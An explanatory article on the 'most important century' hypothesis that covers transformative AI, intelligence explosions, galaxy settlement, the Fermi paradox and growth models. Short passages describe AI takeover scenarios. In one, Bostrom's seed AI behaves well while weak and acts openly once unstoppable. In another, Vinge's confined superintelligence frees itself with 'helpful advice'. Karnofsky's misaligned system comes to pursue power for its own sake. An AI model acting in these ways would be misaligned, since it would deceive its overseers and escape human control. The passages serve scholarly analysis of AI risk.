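# Arguments that transformative AI could arrive this century and shape the long-run future of civilisation

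## What the claim says and the terms it uses

The most important century hypothesis is the claim that the 21st century could matter more to the long-run future than any other, mainly because of artificial intelligence (AI). People who take it seriously think that AI able to do scientific research may appear before 2100, and that it could speed up technology so much that a civilisation able to spread through the galaxy follows soon after. They also think some of that civilisation's character might then stay fixed for a very long time. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, gave the claim its best-known form in a 2021 series of posts on his blog, Cold Takes. He credited most of the ideas to other researchers.

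As of December 2026, AI is advanced enough that the question is not remote. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof by computer the next day, as Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The wider economy has changed far less. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes the effects on the labour market so far as relatively muted.

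### The five steps

Karnofsky's summary on Cold Takes, *The "most important century" blog post series*, has five headings. One deals with the reaction that the idea is too strange to believe. The argument under the other four is as follows.

1. A civilisation that began on Earth could eventually fill the galaxy.
2. AI that automates research could bring this about quickly.
3. Such AI could arrive by 2100.
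4. Choices made around its arrival could have lasting effects.
5. Therefore people should prepare now.

Whether a civilisation could fill the galaxy depends on physics and engineering. Spacecraft would have to reach other stars, and machines build durable settlements there using local materials and starlight.

Whether automated research would get there quickly is mainly a question for economics. Karnofsky thinks a feedback loop ran through most of economic history, in which more resources supported more people, more people had more ideas, and the ideas produced more resources. The loop broke a couple of centuries ago, when population growth levelled off and extra wealth made people richer without adding many more people. AI that does research would restore the loop, because money buys computers and computers can run more researchers. On this account human minds are the present bottleneck,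 a step that nobody can speed up and that therefore limits the whole process. Once AI removes that bottleneck, another may take its place. In a model built by Korinek and colleagues, physical tasks hold research back even when AI does much of the thinking, and faster discovery adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030. They think this is probably too low, since the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.

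The arrival date of transformative AI is hard to forecast. Karnofsky conceded in 2021 that AI forecasting, unlike climate forecasting, had no established field or expert consensus, though he put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at about two in three.

Lock-in is the fixing of a society's rulers, values or institutions for an indefinite time, possibly billions of years. Rulers have always died and their successors have changed course, so the claim that AI could have such lasting effects needs a mechanism. Karnofsky, in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, suggests one that relies on digital people, hypothetical conscious persons who exist as software and could be copied and run at different speeds. Whoever designed their virtual world could make it reset itself whenever, say, a particular religion gained or lost dominance. Engineers might one day find out whether this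 is possible, but whether anyone would get the power to do it depends on politics.

The claim that people should prepare is an ethical conclusion that does not follow from the facts alone. One argument for it relies on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a major part of what makes actions right or wrong. *The Most Important Century*, the collected edition of Karnofsky's Cold Takes series, argues that events matter more when they affect more people, and that far more people will live over the coming billions of years than over the next few generations. Knowing that the stakes are high is not enough to decide what to do. Karnofsky says that many of the available actions might make things worse, and he closes with a "Call to Vigilance" instead of a call to action. He advises people to do what looks good on almost any view, and otherwise to get into a better position to act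 later.

### Names for powerful AI

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The term comes from Open Philanthropy's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), where Karnofsky also gave more concrete tests, any one of which would probably be enough. AI would meet the first if it could do, unaided, everything that human scientists do to develop a technology that then drives a change on that scale. It would meet the second if it could perform, unaided and at a similar cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016. It would meet the third if the AI technology drove the change directly, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons could.

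Many readers took the phrase to mean something smaller. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser attributed this partly to talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to a much milder change. He charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history and found that they shifted far more after the original industrial revolution than after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. According to *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, some writers use the term more loosely, for changes on the scale of electricity. In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, the economists Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal set out questions about transformative AI, which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports is defined as AI that raises the growth of total-factor productivity (the part of output that extra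 labour and capital do not explain) to at least three to five times its historical rate.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do. The term describes a system's abilities, whereas "transformative AI" describes its effect on the world, so a system could be one without being the other. An AI could transform the world through a single field of science and be poor at most others. A system could also qualify as AGI years before offices and factories put it to use.

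That difference helps in interpreting claims made in 2026 that AGI had arrived. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought AGI had come, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company NVIDIA, said without qualification that it had. Neither man specified a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), and no test is generally accepted. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* found that AGI arrived years ago by some older definitions, while today's systems still lack faculties that other definitions treat as essential. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) proposes measuring AGI by giving AI the cognitive tests that psychologists use on people, with the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult counted as 100%.

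Karnofsky's argument does not depend on how that dispute ends. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* he describes PASTA, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", as AI that can do all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. It might be one system or many, with some writing papers, some criticising designs and some managing the rest. PASTA need not be good at anything unrelated to research, so it is a less demanding standard than AGI. But it would have to do much more than automate one kind of research, such as proving theorems. It would also have to plan experiments, design manufacturing processes and find cheaper ways to make more PASTA.

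Misaligned AI is AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend and that conflict with human interests. Karnofsky imagines developers who train a system to advance technology or make money. During training, success often coincides with controlling more electric power, so the system comes to pursue it for its own sake, and nobody notices until the system has become very capable. Machines that had displaced humanity could still settle the galaxy themselves, in which case the error would last as long as they did.

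### Growth rates and prior probabilities

An economy that grows by a constant percentage each year grows exponentially. Each yearly increase is larger than the last because the percentage applies to a larger total. At 2% a year, an economy doubles in about 35 years, quadruples in about 70, and reaches eight times its original size in about 105. For any annual growth rate g, written as a fraction, the doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln(1 + g).

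Explosive growth means growth of the world economy by more than 30% a year. At 30%, output doubles in a little over two and a half years and grows about fourteenfold in a decade. The same increase takes about 130 years at 2%. The loop of ideas and resources could make growth faster than exponential. In exponential growth the doubling time stays the same, but if each round of ideas speeds up the next, the doubling time shrinks.

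A prior probability is the probability one gives to a claim before considering the specific evidence for it. Suppose fire breaks out in a flat on one evening in 10,000 and always sets off the smoke alarm, while burnt toast sets it off on one evening in 100. Over 10,000 evenings the household hears about 101 alarms, one of them caused by fire. An alarm therefore raises the probability of fire about a hundredfold, but only from a prior of 0.01% to about 1%.

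The same reasoning lies behind a common objection to the claim about our century. A civilisation that lasts for billions of years contains more than ten million centuries, and someone who treats them all alike starts with odds of less than one in ten million that ours is the most important. Much of the dispute is about whether those are the right starting odds. A small probability can justify action, but Karnofsky thinks the chance is a good one and does not rely on this argument. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, he raised the possibility that much of the practical programme might follow even from a 0.1% chance, but said he was not really sure it would.

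### How much the claim asserts

Karnofsky deliberately uses the word "could" in each of the factual steps. He lists reasons why humanity might never settle the galaxy (it may be impossible, people may not want to, or they may die out first) and gives them a combined probability of more than half. He claims only that settlement is reasonably likely.

*The Wild and Wacky Claims of Karnofsky's Most Important Century*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a vague "could" wins agreement from people who would reject most of the precise claims it might stand for, and that the probabilities are scattered unsystematically through later posts. The second criticism is a little harsh on the forecasts of AI's arrival, since Karnofsky gives figures for those in the opening roadmap. The essay's objection to "most important" is stronger, because he distinguishes two meanings of the phrase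 but offers no measure for comparing centuries under either. In the weaker meaning, this is the century in which humans as we know them have their best chance to shape the move to a world where they are no longer the main force in events. The stronger meaning, which he thought about half as likely, requires that values locked in this century go on to govern the whole galaxy. One can still judge the steps of the argument without ranking centuries, and Karnofsky admits that he chose the phrase largely as a wake-up call.

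The claim also concerns this century, while much of the debate in 2026 is about this decade. Korinek and colleagues work out three scenarios for the years to 2030, without assigning them probabilities. In the most extreme, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the economy grows by 15% a year, which is half the threshold for explosive growth. Their model does not allow for rapid advances in robotics. If growth were still modest at the end of 2030, forecasts of imminent upheaval would look wrong, but the claim could still prove true in the remaining seventy years of the century.

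"Important" does not mean "good" here. Karnofsky thinks it is very unclear whether the change would be for the better, and he does not assume that spreading through the galaxy would be good, especially if it stopped other forms of life from ever emerging. Digital people might live without disease or poverty, or they might live under rulers whose control of the virtual world gave them absolute power. 80,000 Hours' *This could be the most important century* describes his attitude as neither rejoicing nor despair.

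### What is left if a step fails

The full conclusion needs all four factual steps to be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be about 41%. Each uncertain step lowers the probability of the full conclusion, even when every step sounds plausible. Much of the argument, though, does not depend on all four steps.

Even if humanity can never settle the galaxy, AI could still automate research and transform life on Earth within decades, and rulers could still entrench themselves in power on one planet. Far fewer lives would be at stake, but the weaker of Karnofsky's two meanings would be unaffected.

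If automated research turns out to be slow, or if AI capable of it does not arrive by 2100, humanity may still settle the galaxy over 500 or 100,000 years. Karnofsky calls this the "conservative" view and says it looks the same as his own on a timeline of the whole galaxy, because people alive today would still live in the brief period before the galaxy was filled. *The Wild and Wacky Claims of Karnofsky's Most Important Century* objects that the thesis was supposed to be about this century. The objection is a good one, and it leaves only a claim about an era, which Karnofsky grants is less urgent for people living now.

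The effects of choices made around the arrival of AI might also fade over time, as the effects of most past generations' choices seem to have done. The change would still be enormous for the people who lived through it, and they would have the usual reasons to prepare for an upheaval, but not the further reason that their choices would determine the future for everyone who came after.

People who reject longtermism can still have reason to prepare for transformative AI. If it has a fair chance of arriving within the lifetimes of people already born, misaligned AI threatens them and their children, and ordinary concern for the living is enough to justify some preparation. How much is justified depends on the probabilities and on whether preparing would help.

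## 1964 to 2021: machine intelligence, human survival and the empty galaxy

Most of the writers whose ideas Karnofsky combined were working on other questions. Some were thinking about computers, some about human extinction, and others about why astronomers had found no sign of other civilisations. Together they supplied most of the reasons for thinking that machines could transform research quickly and that a civilisation from Earth could fill the galaxy.

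### Machines that design machines

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing as a wartime codebreaker, wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. It might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race. The version people still quote comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

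1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would then follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that people would never need to invent anything else after the first such machine, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

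The weak point in Good's argument is the step from one better machine to an explosion. Suppose a machine designs a successor that is 10% better, the successor designs one that is 5% better than itself, and the gain keeps halving. No machine in the series would ever be more than about 21% better than the first. Good called the explosion unquestionable and did not discuss how hard each improvement would be. His definition also compares the machine with one person at a time, whereas large teams design computers.

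The argument also needs somebody to build the first machine. A critic had said on British television that there was no point in making a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary ability, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one "at double the cost", but he gave no calculation. He suggested valuing the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times the worth to the world of the economist John Maynard Keynes, though he was uncertain whether the value would be positive or negative. In an earlier piece, Good (1962) wanted the world eventually to have only one such machine, under United Nations control, in case several came into conflict.

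Good predicted that an ultraintelligent machine would probably exist before 2000, but none did. He was closer about the method, which he expected to be a very large artificial neural network that would learn partly by reinforcement and handle ordinary language well.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had been promoting a similar idea since 1983, as he recalled in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. AI enthusiasts had been giving the same thirty-year forecast for three decades, so he also gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a singularity, a point past which existing models of the world stop working.

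Vinge based his dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. That trend can indicate when machines will have enough raw power, but he admitted that the software would probably take many false starts. He also said he could be wrong if single neurons do far more than most researchers assumed. In that case, the computers of 1992 could have been ten billion times less powerful than a brain. Hardware progress might then level off because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complicated chips. His thirty years ended in 2023 without a singularity, but his wider range has four years left.

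Vinge was much more pessimistic than Good about controlling an ultraintelligent machine. He thought it would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits, and he did not believe that anyone could safely confine it. He argued that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the jailers would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that would also set the prisoner free.

### A dangerous period and what depends on it

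Derek Parfit, an Oxford philosopher with no particular interest in computers, came to believe through ethics that the present is unusually important. MacAskill (2020) quotes and tests his remarks in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*. In 1984 Parfit wrote that "the next few centuries will be the most important in ...". In 2011 he called the present "the hinge of history", because science was giving humans growing power over their surroundings and themselves. If people used that power wisely for a few centuries, humanity would survive its most dangerous period and could then spread through the galaxy. By 2015 he thought it fairly likely that no other intelligent beings existed in the observable universe. If so, humanity might be the only possible source of a galaxy-wide civilisation, and it could destroy itself before creating one.

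MacAskill points out that Parfit's books assert the claim without arguing for it. Parfit did give one argument in the 2015 talk, that people living on several worlds would be much harder to wipe out, so the danger is greatest before they spread.

The astronomer Carl Sagan had told a similar story in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). A species learns enough science to destroy itself, then either learns restraint and survives its "time of perils" or perishes. Sagan noticed that the technology that could wipe us out can also take us to other planets, and that both abilities arrived in a few centuries of the Earth's 4.5-billion-year history. Someone dropped onto the Earth at a random moment in that history would have less than one chance in 10 million of landing in those centuries.

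This makes the present decisive only if the danger eventually passes. If the risk of extinction stayed at 1% per century for ever, humanity could expect to last about another 10,000 years, and surviving this century would gain it little more than that. If the risk fell almost to zero after a few dangerous centuries, surviving them could gain it billions of years. People must also be able to reduce the danger, or it would give them no reason to act differently.

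Nick Bostrom, another Oxford philosopher, estimated the gain in his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste". He assumed that the local supercluster of galaxies holds about ten trillion stars and that each could support ten billion people, which makes 10^23 people alive at once. If each person lived for a century, every second of delay in settling those stars would mean roughly 30 trillion fewer lives. Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than settling the stars sooner, because they will last for billions of years and a delay loses only a small fraction of that time, whereas extinction loses all of it. If the settled future lasts at least a billion years, reducing the risk of losing it by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years.

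The calculation assumes that failing to create a happy life is a loss comparable to ending one. Many people reject that assumption, and so find the figure of 10^23 much less persuasive. The calculation also assumes that settlers can reach the stars and that their lives would be worth living.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* connected these stakes to Good's intelligence explosion. *Superintelligence 8*, a set of reading-group notes, summarises a scenario in which researchers build a "seed" AI that helps to improve itself and in time does most of the improving. It makes a long-term plan, behaves well while it is weak, and acts openly once nobody can stop it. Bostrom thought the first superintelligence might well gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to get its way against everyone else. Its goals would then determine the use of the cosmic endowment, his term for all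 the matter and energy that a civilisation from Earth could ever reach. He estimated that these resources could support at least 10^85 computer operations, enough to run 10^58 human lives in software.

Bostrom compared our position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas. His book *Superintelligence* adds that humans have one advantage, since they make the first move. The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted the comparison. He accepted Bostrom's point that a fairly small increase in brain size came before humanity's great gain in power, but argued that much larger increases earlier in evolution had brought no such gain. Davis suggested that a superintelligence might stand to us as an elephant stands to a mouse. His objection applies to the idea that a lead in intelligence must bring control of everything else, an idea that Good's argument does not require.

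### How a civilisation could reach other galaxies

In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed ranking civilisations by the power they use. Type I, which humanity has not yet reached, uses roughly the power available on one planet. Type II uses the whole output of a star (3.8 × 10^26 watts for the sun), and Type III uses the output of a galaxy.

In 1975 the astronomer Michael Hart argued that settlers travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could cross the galaxy within a couple of million years, even if they paused at each stop to build new ships. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler made the argument with self-copying machines instead of settlers. If a probe landed on an asteroid and made two copies of itself, and each copy did the same, the probes would outnumber the galaxy's 250 billion stars after only 38 doublings. Most of the time needed to spread across the galaxy would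 then be spent travelling. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) gives the usual estimate of that time as 1 to 100 million years, compared with about 10 billion years for the age of the galaxy's disc.

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) extended the idea to other galaxies. They call their method exploratory engineering, the search for designs that known physics allows and future engineers could plausibly build. They assume that people will eventually be able to do whatever nature does, and that machines can do any task that people can. They expect AI and self-copying machines to be available within the next few millennia.

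The payload is a replicator, a machine that copies itself on arrival, and in their design it weighs 30 grams. An acorn weighs about a gram and can build a tree that makes more acorns. They allow 30 times as much for the replicator because it needs an AI and manipulator arms and must get its materials from an asteroid. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, taken from a detailed 1980 design that relied on much more ordinary technology.

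**Slowing down.** A fixed launcher on the home side provides the speed, so the probe carries only the fuel it needs to stop. The mass it must start with follows from the relativistic rocket equation:

starting mass / final mass = exp( artanh(v/c) / u )

Here v is the speed the probe must lose, c is the speed of light, and u is the exhaust speed as a fraction of c. For a fission rocket, u is about 0.04, so a probe stopping from half the speed of light must start with about a million times the mass of its payload. A 30-gram payload therefore needs a starting mass of about 31 tonnes, which the paper rounds up to 35.

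At 99% of the speed of light, a dust grain of about a billionth of a gram hits a probe with the energy of a grenade. The number of probes needed for one to get through is exp(dAρ), where d is the distance, A is the probe's cross-section and ρ is the density of dangerous grains. For the farthest galaxies at the highest speed, this number is about 31, so the plan is to send 40. At the lower speeds, two are enough.

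**Energy.** The power comes from a Dyson swarm, a cloud of mirrors and collectors orbiting the sun, made from half the mass of Mercury. Machines begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet and use a tenth of the power to throw material into space, where it becomes more collectors after five years. Those collectors beam back power to mine the next batch, so mining speeds up and Mercury is gone in 31 years, with most of its mass leaving in the last four.

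Launching the fusion version's roughly 1.5 billion probes takes 1.37 × 10^30 joules of kinetic energy, or about 9 × 10^20 joules each. The launcher wastes half of the energy it draws, so it needs twice that total. The swarm supplies a third of the sun's output, so the launch takes 21,600 seconds, the six hours of the paper's title.

| Rocket used to stop | Speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass | Galaxies in reach | Energy collection, 30 g replicator | Energy collection, 500 t replicator |
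|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 t | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 t | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

Each replicator would build its own swarm on arrival and send probes to nearby stars, so two or three generations of machines could occupy nearly every star within reach.

The sun's output, the mass of Mercury and the rocket equation are well established, but the 30-gram replicator is a guess by analogy with seeds, and nobody knows how to build one. Armstrong and Sandberg say they chose the fission rocket's 90% efficiency somewhat arbitrarily. Because the rocket equation is exponential, halving that efficiency would increase the probe's mass from 31 tonnes to nearly 10,000. If there were ten times as many dangerous dust grains, the number of probes needed for the most distant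 galaxies would rise from 31 to about 700 trillion. Armstrong and Sandberg name the efficiency and dust assumptions as the weakest in the design, and they concede that dust inside the Milky Way may rule out launching directly from the sun.

For the most important century hypothesis, though, expansion across the Milky Way is enough. Probes could cross it at far lower speeds, where fuel and dust are much smaller problems, and even the 500-tonne replicator adds only thousands of years to a journey that takes far longer. It remains uncertain whether engineers can make a machine that copies itself from raw rock and still works after a very long flight, although no law of physics seems to forbid it. *Eternity in six hours* gives only a vague timeframe for when they could do it, the "next few millennia".

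Civilisations might also be unable or unwilling to expand. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* suggests that they may be unable to sustain exponential growth, as people on Earth may be, and so never fill a galaxy. But Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme needs exponential growth for only about three decades. They add that reluctance to expand could explain an empty galaxy only if it held for every faction of every civilisation, since one religious group or band of exiles could launch the probes by itself.

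### Why the sky looks empty

If settlement is that easy, another civilisation should have done it already. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where are they?" The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the expectation that so many stars must have produced other civilisations and the absence of any sign of them. Intergalactic travel makes the paradox worse because, by Armstrong and Sandberg's count, probes that set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from more than two and a half million galaxies.

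One possible answer is worrying. If civilisations often arise and always destroy themselves before they spread, our own prospects are poor. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the paradox comes mostly from a mistake in handling uncertainty. The usual way to estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy, N, is the Drake equation:

N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

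R is the number of stars formed each year, f_p is the fraction with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets in each such system. The next three terms are the fraction of those planets that develop life, the fraction of planets with life that develop intelligence, and the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable. L is the number of years a detectable civilisation lasts. Researchers usually choose a single best guess for each term and multiply them.

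Suppose a galaxy has 100 billion stars, and the chance of a civilisation at each is equally likely to be one in a billion or one in ten trillion. The expected number of civilisations is 100 in the first case and 0.01 in the second, which averages to about 50. The chance that the galaxy is empty is a little under 50%, because the lower figure has a 50% chance of being true, and if it is, the galaxy is almost certainly empty. Anyone who treats 50 as the known number will wrongly think an empty galaxy is practically impossible.

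Sandberg and colleagues give a version with nine factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If every factor is 0.1, the expected number of civilisations is again 100 and the chance of an empty galaxy is 3.7 × 10^-44. When they drew the factors at random, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time.

They then did this for the Drake equation in two ways. First they mixed and matched other researchers' published estimates for each term. Then they used their own ranges. The widest by far was for the rate at which life originates, which they judged current science leaves uncertain by 200 orders of magnitude or more. Those ranges give N a mean of 27 million but a median of 0.32. Finally they accounted for astronomers' failure to find signs of other civilisations.

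| Basis of the estimate | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Published estimates, recombined | 30% | 10% |
| Their own ranges | 52% | 38% |
| ...and no signals from 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| ...and no Type III civilisations in 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| ...and nobody has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The last row assumes that civilisations which arise go on to settle the galaxy, so the 99.6% is not evidence that settlement is possible. Anyone who doubts that interstellar travel works has little reason to move far from the 52%.

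That 52% depends heavily on a judgement about how often life begins. Sandberg and colleagues centre their estimate on one origin of life per habitable planet, which is generous, but they spread it so widely that about 42% of the probability falls below one per ten billion planets. Much of the 38% chance of an otherwise empty universe comes from this wide spread. They accept that their result can rest on this term alone, and argue that the spread reflects real ignorance of how chemistry becomes biology. The recombined estimates are a useful check because they do not rely on this spread, and they still give a nearly one in three chance that the galaxy is otherwise empty.

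Häggström and Verendel have shown that the reasoning about what the silence implies can change if the factors rise and fall together, though Sandberg and colleagues found only a modest effect in the two cases they tried. Astronomers may also be failing to recognise civilisations that exist. If there is some probability that they would miss every civilisation for the same reason, the figures move back towards the second row of the table by that proportion.

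The analysis removes one reason for pessimism. Evidence against a product of several factors mostly lowers our estimates of the factors that were most uncertain to begin with. The absence of alien signals therefore suggests that life rarely starts, but is very weak evidence about whether civilisations tend to be short-lived. Karnofsky later relied on the galaxy's emptiness as a sign that nobody has claimed it yet.

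### Loud aliens

The economist Robin Hanson and three co-authors began from a different puzzle, that humanity seems to have appeared too early. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models life as having to pass several "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n steps within time T grows as T^n. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times likelier to produce a civilisation. Small stars can last a thousand or more times as long as the sun, so most civilisations ought to appear around them in the distant future. In the model, over 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

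Their explanation is that civilisations have a deadline for appearing. Some "grabby" civilisations expand quickly, visibly change the space they control and prevent new civilisations from arising inside it. Once they have filled the universe, no new ones can arise, so any civilisation that sees an empty sky must have appeared early.

The model has three unknowns, and they estimate each from something we can observe.

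- **The number of hard steps** comes from the Earth's history. Steps that are completed in time tend to be evenly spaced, whatever their difficulty. The Earth has perhaps 1.1 billion years left for complex life, which points to about 4 steps, while life's first appearance after some 0.4 billion years points to about 12. They use 6.
- **The birth rate of grabby civilisations** comes from treating our own date as a typical one for such a civilisation to begin.
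- **The speed of expansion** comes from the fact that we see no alien regions in the sky. Slow expanders would be visible for a long time before they arrived, so these must travel at close to the speed of light.

On these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the universe, and it would take 200 million to 2 billion years for us to meet one. Each would end up with 100,000 to 30 million galaxies. That is at most about a hundredth of the 4 billion that Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest probes could reach if they had no competition, but far more than the single galaxy in Karnofsky's argument.

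If grabby civilisations develop from quiet ones, the model implies that another quiet civilisation could have existed in our galaxy only if fewer than about one in 10,000 quiet civilisations go on to expand. Finding the ruins of one nearby would therefore be bad news about our own chances of expanding.

Critics can question whether there is a puzzle to explain. Planets of small stars may be uninhabitable because of flares, or because one side always faces the star. If so, humanity is not so early. Hanson and colleagues reply that this objection assumes life needs a planet much like ours, whereas ocean worlds seem to be common and would avoid most of these problems. Nobody knows whether an ocean world could produce a civilisation, so it remains unclear whether there is a puzzle. The model also assumes that humanity has some chance of becoming grabby within about ten million years and, as in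 the last row of the table above, that large-scale settlement is possible.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) disputes that expansion must be easy to see. Machines might spread without capturing most of the light of the stars they pass. Surveys for Type III civilisations would then miss them, and searching for artefacts on the Moon would make more sense. Hanson and colleagues had allowed for a version of this, in which alien regions look only subtly different and grow more slowly. Astronomers should then find long circular arcs across the sky marking the regions' borders. Armstrong and Sandberg also thought that taking over the cosmos discreetly would be only slightly harder than doing so openly. If hidden machines from elsewhere are already here, the galaxy only looks unclaimed, and how far a civilisation from Earth could spread might depend on what they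 allowed.

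## 1993 to 2021: what the history of economic growth suggests

Physics doesn't determine when a civilisation from Earth could begin to spread, and Armstrong and Sandberg's "next few millennia" is too broad to show whether it could happen this century. The case for an earlier date comes largely from economic history. Economic growth has sped up enormously over the last ten thousand years, and several researchers think that whatever caused this could take effect again once machines do research.

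### More people, more ideas

Any number of people can use an idea at once, unlike a plough or an acre of land. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer built a theory of population by combining this reasoning with Thomas Malthus's assumption that population rises to the largest size that existing technology can feed.

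The simplest version of the model has three parts.

1. Output is Y = A × p^α, where A is the level of technology and p is population. The exponent α is less than 1 because the supply of land does not grow, so each extra worker adds less than the last.
2. Income per person, Y/p, stays at subsistence. Better technology therefore produces more people instead of richer people, and population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology.
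3. Technology grows at the rate g × p, where g measures how inventive each person is.

Together these give

growth rate of population = g × p / (1 − α)

so the growth rate is proportional to population itself. The theory applies to the whole world, or to places cut off from it, because inventions cross borders. Kremer pointed out that Belgium was rich without having invented much of the technology it used.

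In Kremer's table, world population was about 125,000 in one million BC and grew by 0.0003% a year. By 1960 it was three billion and growing by 2% a year. Population had increased about 24,000-fold and its growth rate about 6,800-fold. The two rose only loosely in proportion, but under ordinary exponential growth the rate would have stayed constant.

Kremer also compared five regions that had no contact with one another. According to Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), their levels of technology in 1500 ranked in the same order as their populations in 10,000 BC. Chance alone would produce that match one time in 120. But five regions is a small sample, and the larger ones may have had other advantages, such as more species worth domesticating.

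Kremer knew that the simple model fails for recent decades. In his fuller version, population takes time to catch up with technology, so incomes rise in the meantime, and once incomes are high, people have fewer children. Davidson says the loop that Karnofsky described broke around 1880, when birth rates in developed countries began to fall even though people were getting richer.

### Growth that reaches infinity on a date

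Suppose an economy takes 32 years to double, then 16, then 8, then 4, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. The sum 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + … never passes 64. The economy doubles six times in the first 63 years and would have to double infinitely many more times in the 64th.

The general equation behind this is

g = s × y^B

where y is the size of the economy, g is its growth rate, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth responds to size. If B is 0, the growth rate never changes and growth is exponential. If B is 1, as in Kremer's simple model, each doubling takes half as long as the last. Solving the equation for an economy of size y₀ that now grows at the rate g₀ gives its size after t years:

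y = y₀ / (1 − B × g₀ × t)^(1/B)

The denominator reaches zero when t = 1 / (B × g₀), and y is then infinite. With B equal to 1 and growth of 1.56% a year, this happens after 64 years, as in the example. This happens later if B is smaller, but it happens for any B above zero.

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of population figures. They predicted, apparently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth stopped following the curve long before then, peaking at 2.1% a year in 1968.

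David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, instead fitted economic output, whose growth has not slowed as much. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) uses estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The series starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC, when four million people lived on $400 a year each, and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019. A simple curve of the kind above fits it very well.

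A smooth curve leaves out shocks such as plagues and wars, so Roodman built a version in which random shocks raise or lower output and affect all later growth. He ran it 10,000 times from each end of the series. Starting in 10,000 BC, output had become infinite by 1527 in half the simulations. Starting in 2019, the median year for this was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. Davidson reports that explosive growth begins in 2043 in the same model, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065.

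Those ranges account for random events and the difficulty of fitting the curve, but not for the possibility that it is the wrong curve. Roodman's calculation gave a chance of one in 10^69 that output would never explode, and nobody should be that sure about the economy. He also tested the model by fitting it only to the data before a given date and calculating how likely the next figure was. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in about nine in ten of the simulations, and all four figures since 1990 were low compared with the simulations. He concluded that growth in the 19th century broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

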